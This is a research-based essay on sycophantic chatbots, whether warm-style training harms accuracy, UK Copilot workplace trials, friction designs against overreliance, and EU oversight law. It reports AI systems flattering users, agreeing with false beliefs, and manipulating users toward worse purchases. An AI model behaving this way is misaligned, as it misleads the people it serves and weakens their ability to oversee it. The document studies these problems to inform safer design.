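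The experiment doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers, because they never saw the test of misconceptions and there is no correct answer about the four-day week. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement, and the experiment can't separate the two. In a practical task, another 198 people used the chatbots to improve emails, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

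Sycophantic chatbots can also mislead people without saying anything false. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule from examples. Of those using an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random examples. Examples chosen to fit a user's guess seem to confirm it but give little information about whether it is right.

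### Training models to be warm

A model could in principle have a warm manner and still correct people instead of sycophantically agreeing with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this holds in practice. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

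| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| On its own | 7.4 |
| With a remark that the user feels sad | 11.9 |
| With the user's own wrong answer | 11.0 |
| With a wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The researchers and their university give a headline figure of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models and kinds of question, because the averages are mostly lower. Even so, on plain questions the warm models made about 60% more errors than the originals, averaged across the four tests.

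The researchers also checked several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did so on mathematics, so the training hadn't made them generally less capable. Most importantly, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

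### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this control wasn't enough. They trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with warm rewriting and once with the original replies. If warmth does the damage, the original replies should do little harm. These were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that the Oxford researchers had used:

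| Test | Llama: original / warm | Qwen: original / warm | DeepSeek: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| General knowledge | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss across the nine pairs is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss for these models. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to training on long, chatty conversations and then testing on short factual questions.

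The two results can both be right. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations as the Oxford study used, and small models may lose more knowledge in retraining. The smallest model in the Oxford study was also the only one to do markedly worse on general knowledge, and it wasn't among the three that got the cold training. The cold training also used rewritten replies, whose terseness might protect a model from damage that the original replies would cause. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train large models on the unchanged replies.

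Telling a chatbot to be warm can reduce its accuracy even without retraining. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. But it got its best score on the same test when they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Llama's mathematics score rose when they told it to be warm in every reply, so the effect depends on the model and the task.

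*FIGS* (2026) reports that, in tests, eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made most of them worse at giving support when it was appropriate.

### When people notice flattery

People can recognise a sycophantic chatbot when asked to judge one. In tests of the questionnaire *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference for psychology.

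Many users also dislike flattery from chatbots. Their complaints helped end the GPT-4o update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people discuss ChatGPT's flattery, found serious concern in about 9% of the discussions, for instance that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts. Others were grateful for the validation, including one who credited it with improving someone's mental health.

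People often fail to notice flattery directed at them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Agreement is harder to recognize as flattery than gushing praise is, because most people already think they are right. In Mittal's study, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology until the researchers asked.

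This may be why the GPT-4o update did well in a trial but badly in public. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a single answer, and the first compliment is pleasant. People learn that the compliments are worthless when they get the same praise for a bad idea as for a good one, or see a stranger's screenshot of such praise. Time alone doesn't seem to teach them this, since people in the three-week study didn't tire of feeling understood, though that chatbot may have flattered them more subtly than GPT-4o did its users in April 2025.

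### The ratings loop

Cheng and colleagues worry that these tendencies reinforce each other: people reward pleasing answers, developers train models on those rewards, and people then trust and use the more pleasing models. The evidence varies from step to step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People rate pleasing answers higher | Shown in experiments |
| A developer uses ratings in training | Confirmed by OpenAI for GPT-4o |
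| Those ratings make the model more sycophantic | Inferred by OpenAI, which calls it likely |
| People trust the sycophantic model more | Shown in experiments, though the effect is modest |
| They use it more and supply more ratings | Inferred from what people say they would do |

The third step matters most, because without it people's preference for agreement wouldn't change the models. It is plausible, since Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which human raters sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user, even though those answers were no more truthful. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with user ratings and one without, and compare how often each defers to a user who is wrong.

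The last step also needs data on behaviour. The three-week study can't show whether people would have come back more often on their own, because the researchers set the schedule of conversations.

Developers can also interrupt the loop. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and would be willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users liked it. That policy is hard to sustain commercially if people prefer a rival's more agreeable chatbot, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits before release.

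### From trusting advice to handing over authority

The chatbots in these experiments could only talk to people, not act for them. The closest any of the researchers came to measuring delegation was asking people whether they intended to act on the advice, which they would still do themselves. Someone might believe a chatbot that tells her she was right to keep a customer's deposit, and ask it again next time, without letting it answer the customer.

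The gains in trust were also fairly small. In the live chats, approval raised trust by less than half a point on a scale of about seven. That might persuade someone who was already thinking of connecting her email account, but it seems unlikely to persuade someone who had ruled it out. In Merritt's X-ray experiment, liking an automated aid predicted early reliance on it, which suggests that the effect could extend beyond conversation. But that system, too, only gave advice.

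Sycophancy might do more harm once an agent has authority. If Ruth tells an agreeable agent to email all her customers about a price cut she can't afford, it may praise the plan and send the emails. An objection might have stopped her, so the agent's agreeableness could hurt her even if it never led her to give the agent more authority.

Researchers could test delegation with a small addition to the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They could offer to have the chatbot write and send the message instead, with or without showing it to the participant first, and count how many people in each group accepted.

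## Enjoyment and measured results in workplace AI trials

Ruth decides for herself what her assistant may do, but in a large organisation the employer usually decides, often for thousands of people. Employers could extend the use of AI because it improves the work or because staff like it. British government departments have published detailed evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Readers can use these evaluations to compare how people felt about the tool with how well it performed.

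### A thousand licences at the Department for Business and Trade

The UK's Department for Business and Trade describes its pilot in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department had 1,000 licences for October to December 2024. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November, it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, and how satisfied they were. Researchers also interviewed 19 people and watched another 11 do set tasks.

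Copilot had limited authority in this pilot. It could draw on work content that its user had permission to see, but it mostly produced text for a person to use, edit or throw away.

Of the 300 people whose diaries the department analysed, 72% were satisfied with Copilot overall and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Most of the rest skipped the question, and 89% of those who gave an opinion were satisfied. Use was fairly low, however. On an average working day, 30% of licence holders used Copilot, and the average person took 1.14 actions with it. Satisfaction is the nearest available measure of enjoyment, because the department didn't ask whether people enjoyed using Copilot, but people can be satisfied with a tool without enjoying it.

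Enthusiasts were probably over-represented among the diaries, since people who found Copilot useless had little reason to spend a week writing about it. Based on the published percentages, about 35% of volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the randomly chosen staff, who hadn't asked for a licence. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but only about 54 diaries came from the randomly chosen staff.

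The department adjusted the time savings by counting the time people spent on a task as a loss if they didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. Suppose Ruth makes a picture for her menu in half an hour with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The department would record a saving of an hour and a half if she would have made the picture anyway, but a loss of half an hour if she wouldn't have. This adjustment turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on images into a loss of 0.5 hours, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The rule is harsh, because extra work can be worth doing, but without it the diary figures would include savings of hours that nobody would have spent.

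### Satisfied users and wrong spreadsheets

The pilot measured quality independently only in the observed tasks. People did a made-up assignment with or without Copilot, and an analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Uses that satisfied diary keepers | Hours saved, from diaries | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Time with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
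| Summarising reports | at least 74% | 0.8 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing emails | at least 74% | 0.2 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 7:30 / 7:43 |
| Data analysis | at least 74% | 0.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Slides | 54% | 0 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 |

Copilot users summarised reports better and in less than a third of the time. They took longer to analyse data and did it worse, but the participants who kept diaries were mostly satisfied with Copilot's data analysis and thought it saved them over half an hour each time.

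Diary keepers were much less happy with Copilot's slides, which also got poor marks. Perhaps people can easily see that a slide is bad but can't tell a wrong spreadsheet total from a right one just by looking. If so, employers can learn little about quality from satisfaction unless mistakes are easy to see.

Eleven people is a small sample for these conclusions. Each comparison involved at most three people with Copilot and three without, so one skilled analyst in either group could have changed the result. The department's reading is also too generous. By its own account, the results conflicted on two of the four tasks, yet it concludes that the observed tasks show similar trends to the diaries and that this suggests bias in the diaries had little effect.

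The department also found no robust evidence that saving time made people more productive, and the six colleagues without licences whom it consulted hadn't noticed any improvement. It collected little data on this, so Copilot may have raised productivity without anyone detecting it. Some people used the time they saved for policy work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. A walk benefits the person taking it and is a good reason to like Copilot, but it wouldn't show up in the department's output.

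### Nineteen minutes a day

The Department for Work and Pensions ran a larger trial between October 2024 and March 2025 and added a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a survey of 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who didn't. Of those who had it, 95% were satisfied with its performance. Half remembered being "extremely interested" in having a licence when they first heard about Copilot, and 77% were extremely interested when the department asked about extending it.

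The department estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Staff in both groups reported how long they spent on eight routine tasks, and the researchers compared the answers after adjusting for grade, age, type of job, interest in AI and other differences.

This figure seems to be the average saving *per task*, not the total for the day, because the estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average 19.4. Someone who did all eight tasks daily would save 155 minutes, or over a third of a working day. But when the department asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than an hour, so at least one of these measures must be very inaccurate.

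The estimated time saving also depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI, which raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The researchers reason that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a plain comparison with other staff underestimates the saving. They could be right, but since this one adjustment changes the estimate so much, accounting for unmeasured differences between the groups could change it too.

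For example, the Department for Work and Pensions estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes on scheduling, while the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade recorded an average loss of more than half an hour, though from only 14 uses.

The larger trial measured quality by how satisfied people were with their own output, and nobody assessed the work itself. Copilot users scored 0.49 points higher than the comparison group on a seven-point scale, and their job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher. A tool that made people feel more capable could raise both scores without improving anything they wrote. Colleagues praised some users for the kind of work that had previously drawn criticism, so their work may have improved, but the trial couldn't measure that.

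A few interviews hint at what people enjoyed. One person didn't always have time to "play with" Copilot but would "be gutted" to lose it. Another liked having more time for "the interesting part of the work, like when I'm coding". This same person had also asked Copilot to write code and found it very useful, so enjoying a job as a whole evidently doesn't stop someone from handing over parts of it.

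### Better work and better moods at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble provides much stronger evidence that AI can improve both work and mood. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues gave 791 professionals real product development problems and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development.

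AI improved the work significantly. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions. The researchers assigned AI at random, so neither result can be due to enthusiasts volunteering to use it, as the results of the government trials might be.

The experiment doesn't establish that the good mood was a sign of good work. AI could have improved everyone's mood by about the same amount while helping some people far more than others. The happiest AI users would then have produced no better work than the rest, and a manager who used mood to decide where AI was succeeding would be choosing at random. Testing this would require comparing mood with work quality within the group that had AI.

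The experiment varied whether people had AI but not how pleasant it was to use, so it doesn't establish that AI improved the work because people enjoyed it, or that they enjoyed it because the work went well. It was also part of a company training programme, where people may have been more excited about AI than they would be during ordinary work, and four of the researchers work for Procter & Gamble.

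The AI contributed ideas to a proposal that people then submitted, and nobody had to decide whether to give it the authority to launch a product.

### Employees who choose their tools

Two surveys based on UTAUT2 asked employees about AI at work. They disagree about enjoyment.

Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, first studied a small Italian software company whose managers neither required nor promoted AI. After six months, 15 of the 17 developers who answered the second survey were satisfied or very satisfied with their AI tools, although they rated the tools only moderately or somewhat reliable. On five-point scales, they averaged 3.57 for enjoyment and 2.98 for habit.

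That habit score is surprisingly low, given that 88% of the developers used AI at least several times a week. They still chose it deliberately, for some jobs and not others. At the Department for Work and Pensions, too, some people who valued Copilot said they often forgot to use it.

The researchers then surveyed 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms. Performance expectancy was the strongest predictor of their intention to keep using AI, but enjoyment also predicted it. This model left out habit. Among the DeepSeek students, adding habit halved the coefficient for enjoyment. The same could happen here, although developers who use AI deliberately may rely less on habit. Like Mittal's study of frequent users, the survey missed anyone who had stopped using AI.

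In the other survey, enjoyment made no significant difference to whether employees intended to use AI. Pomrehn and Göttel, in *Are Entrepreneurial Employees More Inclined to Accept Artificial Intelligence?*, questioned 224 employees in German-speaking countries who had used AI at work. Their intention to use it was associated with performance expectancy (0.36) and ease of use (0.20), but hardly at all with enjoyment (0.08) or habit (0.01).

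Enjoyment seemed to matter more for older employees, the reverse of what UTAUT2 predicts. But this was one of 52 tests of whether some characteristic changed the strength of a relationship. Two or three of those would look significant by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated before any company acts on it.

Differences in how much choice workers had over their tools could explain why the surveys disagree. Small Italian firms tend to let developers pick their own tools, so those developers can act on what they enjoy. Pomrehn and Göttel left the price of AI out of their model because employers choose and pay for it. They also found almost no relation between employees' intention to use AI and how much they used it (0.05, not significant). That would make sense if the job determined how much people used AI, whatever they intended. But the surveys also differ in occupation, country and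 questions, so this explanation is only a guess. Neither survey measured how reliable the tools were or asked what people let them do without approval.

### Managers, colleagues and training

Pressure from an employer can look like enthusiasm. Some companies require staff to use generative AI, and Calefato and colleagues give Microsoft as an example. When use is required, usage logs may look similar for people who hate the tool and people who love it. Employees who know their manager is keen on AI may also rate it generously.

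The British trials involved gentler pressure. Several users at the Department for Work and Pensions said their managers were the main reason they had applied for a licence. Colleagues also spread interest by showing each other what Copilot could do. One user said that after a demonstration, two others applied because "they wanted to play with it". Such influence may create real enjoyment, since people can't discover that they like a tool until they try it. At the Department for Business and Trade, influence could encourage or discourage use, and people whose colleagues or managers had doubts about Copilot tended to use it less.

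Calefato and colleagues conclude that social factors played no significant role among the Italian developers. Their evidence doesn't really support this, because they had trouble measuring social influence and dropped it from their final model.

At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were significantly more satisfied. Practice may have helped them get more out of it, but people who like a tool also spend more time trying it out. Attending the department's own sessions made no clear difference to satisfaction, though these were fairly general, so the result doesn't settle whether training makes people like Copilot more. Staff at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, have to complete 90 minutes of training before they get a licence, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*.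 HMRC could test the effect of training on satisfaction by randomly choosing which new users get the training immediately and which get it a month later.

### From a trial to half a million staff

Organisations usually justify extending AI by its results, especially time saved, and seldom by how much staff like it. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Copilot for 505,000 people, up from about 30,000 in a trial. The main justification was the trial's finding that Copilot saved 43 minutes per person per day. But Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) reported that this figure came from participants' own estimates.

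Such estimates fall somewhere between a feeling and a measured result. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. Civil servants thought Copilot helped with spreadsheets, but the few people tested did worse with it. Someone who likes a tool may well overestimate how much time it saves, so liking it could influence a decision that everyone involved believes is based on results.

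Some trials explicitly count user satisfaction as a benefit. When the UK government tested Copilot across a large group of departments, it defined the tool's value as improvements in efficiency, task completion and overall user satisfaction. That is reasonable when deciding whether to pay for a writing aid, since employers benefit from happier staff.

It is less reasonable when the purchase also includes agents. Microsoft (2026) says the NHS agreement includes software for building, deploying and governing them. HMRC was preparing to switch on agents for its staff in April 2026. Horton (2026) reports in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* that HMRC's head of AI wanted to give the whole organisation "fairly potent AI tools that they can safely play with". He also said it was "almost impossible" to keep track of all the AI activity at HMRC, where teams had sometimes bought similar tools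 separately. An organisation in that position can give AI a great deal of access without anyone having decided how much it should have in total.

These decisions don't prove that employers acted because staff liked the tools. Satisfaction and estimated time savings were both high, so either could have led to the same decision. Decisions about a tool that staff loved but that measurably failed, or one that they found tedious but that worked, would be better evidence. Copilot's data analysis comes close to the first case, so it would help to know whether the Department for Business and Trade discouraged people from using Copilot for it.

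### Why satisfaction is a poor reason to grant more access

When staff say they are satisfied with Copilot, they are rating the tool together with their own corrections. At the Department for Work and Pensions, users consistently reviewed and edited what Copilot wrote. They fixed irrelevant material and the occasional "nonsense sentence", and stayed satisfied. An agent that sent the same text without review would send those errors too, so the 95% satisfaction rate doesn't apply to it.

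Satisfaction ratings also give almost no information about rare but serious errors. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one Copilot action in 1,000 would send confidential information to the wrong person if nobody checked it. The average user in the three-month pilot took 72 actions and would have about a 93% chance (0.999⁷²) of seeing no such error, so satisfaction would hardly change. But if 505,000 people each took 1.14 actions per working day, about 576 of these errors would occur every day. With any error rate this low, most users will have a good experience while the organisation has a serious problem.

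The survey may also leave out the people who suffer from the mistakes. A hospital administrator could be delighted with an agent that clears her inbox, even if it sends a patient a letter with the wrong appointment date. To find such errors, the hospital would have to ask patients or check the letters.

Satisfaction scores still help an employer find out whether people will use a tool and who benefits from it most. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodivergent staff were more likely to recommend Copilot. An accuracy test would not have picked up the benefit described by one person with a hearing disability, who said meetings were less tiring because Copilot kept a record and they didn't need to concentrate on every word.

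Low scores also deserve more weight than high ones when an employer is deciding what an agent may do. People can be happy with a tool because they haven't noticed its mistakes, but they usually have a reason for being unhappy with it. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade were dissatisfied with 36% of their 14 uses of Copilot for scheduling. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result is enough reason for an employer to hesitate before letting an agent rearrange staff calendars. The same staff were mostly satisfied with Copilot's meeting summaries, which is a good reason to keep paying for them, but not to let Copilot send them to attendees before anyone has read them.

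## Oversight rules and designs that do not depend on how a tool feels

If satisfaction is a poor guide to how much authority an agent should have, developers, employers and lawmakers need checks that work whether or not people like the tool. One idea is to make AI slightly harder to use, so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Researchers call this "friction" or "cognitive forcing".

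### Thinking before accepting advice

The best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for it.

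| Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse with its help than without it. People using the forcing designs also did no better overall than those using the ordinary ones. The averages imply that they answered about 67% of the questions correctly when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the ordinary designs, which cancelled most of the gain. Forcing designs make most sense where following a bad suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

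Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex, but average trust (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) didn't differ significantly. The conclusion rests mostly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Those correlations could appear even if everyone found all the designs equally pleasant, because people who trust an AI tend to follow its advice even when it is wrong.

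The dislike was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking, even though they overrelied much less with the forcing designs (57% against 77%). They may have disliked these designs because they felt they were already thinking hard without them. The other half of the participants liked both kinds of design about equally, and their overreliance didn't fall significantly.

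### Friction with chatbots and AI plans

Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that would write text from the start, while another had one that only offered guidance until they had written down a position and an argument for it.

Text copied from the chatbot made up 47% of the average essay in the first group and 27% in the second. The second group reported more effort (5.15 out of 7, against 4.47). But they weren't significantly more frustrated or less satisfied with their essays, so friction doesn't have to make a tool unpopular.

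It's less clear why the friction worked. A third group got access to text generation after a matched delay, regardless of what they had written by then, and copied about as little (25%). The comparison isn't perfect, because researchers recruited that group separately and a timer fault kept some members from getting access on schedule. The default setting could also explain part of the result. Once the chatbot could write text, it stayed in guidance mode until the user switched, and only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked text generation ever asked for any.

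Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages without help from AI. Half of the passages contained an error. The friction in the restricted chatbot had changed how people wrote, but its users were not significantly better at spotting errors than the first group, although they finished faster (17 minutes against 22).

Coding agents often show users a plan before acting. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people think about the plan at that stage. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to imagine what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

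Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. It did significantly better than the "what if" exercise but not significantly better than no exercise, which is the comparison that matters to a developer. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with none. Because the result changed direction, it gives a developer little reason to add the exercise. People rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, although it wasn't the most effective on any measure of accuracy.

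Another test, *AI Watchdog* (2026), found no evidence that adding friction to a warning helps. In the experiment, 150 people talked to a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, for example to steer them towards a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A well-timed warning that they could dismiss cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from no warning. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that the writing made the warning less effective.

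Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction with 24 people. In one, the chatbot's answers were visible only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload, time and people's feeling that the writing was their own. People can feel that a text is theirs without having checked it, though that feeling may still matter to someone writing an essay.

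### Why products tend to lose their checks

A check slows the user down every time, but it helps only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the developer of Ruth's assistant adds a short pause before she can send each of her forty daily drafts, and one draft in a hundred contains a serious mistake. In a five-day week, at most two of her 200 pauses help her catch a serious mistake. The developer will probably remove the pause if they compare versions with and without it and keep the one that users rate higher.

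Buçinca and colleagues warn that, for this reason, fewer people may use systems with cognitive forcing. Su's experiment suggests that developers can find friction people don't mind. But a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have no reason to keep it, since people were about as satisfied without it and the writing took less effort.

None of these studies followed a product over time, so the claim that satisfaction scores lead companies to remove checks is still an inference. Companies can also remove an annoyance without removing the protection, as Anthropic did when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check. But good user ratings can outweigh testers' doubts, as they did when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update.

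### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law could require checks that users wouldn't choose. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
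- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For some biometric identification systems, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

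Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies to someone using AI for purely personal purposes. If Ruth's business were in the EU, her email assistant would almost certainly fall outside these rules, but a tool that ranked applicants for waiter jobs would probably fall within them.

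The duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

It's also doubtful that awareness helps much. In *AI Watchdog*, people who were briefed on manipulative tactics beforehand followed about 60% of the manipulative recommendations, which wasn't significantly less than people who weren't briefed. Colombatto's participants were warned that the AI could make mistakes, but its advice still led them to leave out important steps.

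Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that overreliance is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and argue that its causes don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. For example, a provider designs the screen on which a bank employee reviews loan decisions, while the bank sets how many she must review an hour. Either the design or the quota could lead her to approve decisions without properly checking them. The economist Johannes Walter warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

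Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation. An assistant that is simply pleasant to use falls well short of this threshold. Article 5 would apply to a flattering assistant that persuaded Ruth to connect her bank account only if the flattery seriously impaired her judgement and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

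### Laws on addictive design and companions

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would go further on design. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would prohibit any business from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

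The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and a separate one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding articles.

However, rules on addictive design may miss the problem with agents, because they target products that hold people's attention. An agent can have access to someone's email, calendar and bank card even if that person hardly looks at it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act does address agents that act on people's behalf, but she thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and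 colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well where agents are involved.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has a similar limit. As passed in 2025, it requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and are talking to a machine. It doesn't cover bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations, so Ruth's assistant would be exempt.

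Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's authority by restricting the tools and data it can reach, and by deciding in advance which steps need a person's approval.

### Matching each measure to a cause

People give AI tools too much authority for different reasons, so no single measure will prevent it. For example, a pause does nothing about a default setting that nobody has noticed.

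| Measure | What it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of overreliance, and power to override | Trusting a system too readily | Required in the EU for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Authority tied to logged error rates | Beliefs about reliability that nobody has checked | Only proposed |
| Few approvals, kept for actions nobody can undo | Habit, and the effort of constant prompts | Tested in part, with mixed results |
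| Planted mistakes | Approving by reflex | Tested as a measurement, only proposed as a routine |
| Permissions that expire | Default settings and forgotten access | Only proposed, apart from session-long permissions in some products |
| Automatic review | Habit and effort | Tested, and in use |
| Separate scores for satisfaction and results in purchasing | Mistaking enjoyment for quality | Only proposed |

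### An error threshold for Ruth's assistant

Tying authority to error rates means deciding in advance how reliable an assistant must be before it may do more. Suppose Ruth wants to know when it may send ordinary replies unread. If she catches every mistake when she reads, then reading a draft is worth her time as long as the share of drafts with a mistake (p), multiplied by the average cost of a mistake (L), is greater than the cost of reading (c). She can stop once

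p < c / L

Say reading a draft takes her half a minute, which she values at 20p, and a mistake costs her £20 on average in refunds and lost goodwill. The threshold is then 0.20 / 20, or 1%.

She then needs evidence that the assistant's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n drafts in a row without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 drafts, so 299 clean drafts would give her reasonable confidence. At forty a day, that takes about eight working days.

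This test is strict, because an assistant that makes a mistake in one draft in 200 has only a 22% chance of passing. Ruth could instead allow one mistake in 473 drafts, or two in 628, and have the same confidence. She should choose which test to use before she starts. If she restarts after every mistake until she gets a clean run, a poor assistant will eventually pass by luck.

The threshold depends heavily on how much a mistake costs. If a wrongly paid refund costs £200 on average, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and Ruth needs 2,995 clean refunds, which would take about 29 years at two a week. She should therefore keep approving refunds herself, or cap them at £20. The cap would bring the threshold back up to 1%, but she would still need almost three years of clean refunds.

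Passing the test also doesn't show how well a later version of the assistant would work, or how well this one would handle a new kind of email. Ruth could go on reading four random drafts a day. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, she would have about an 87% chance of noticing at least one mistake within ten working days. Around 18 other mistakes would have gone out unread in that time, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they are.

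### Planted mistakes

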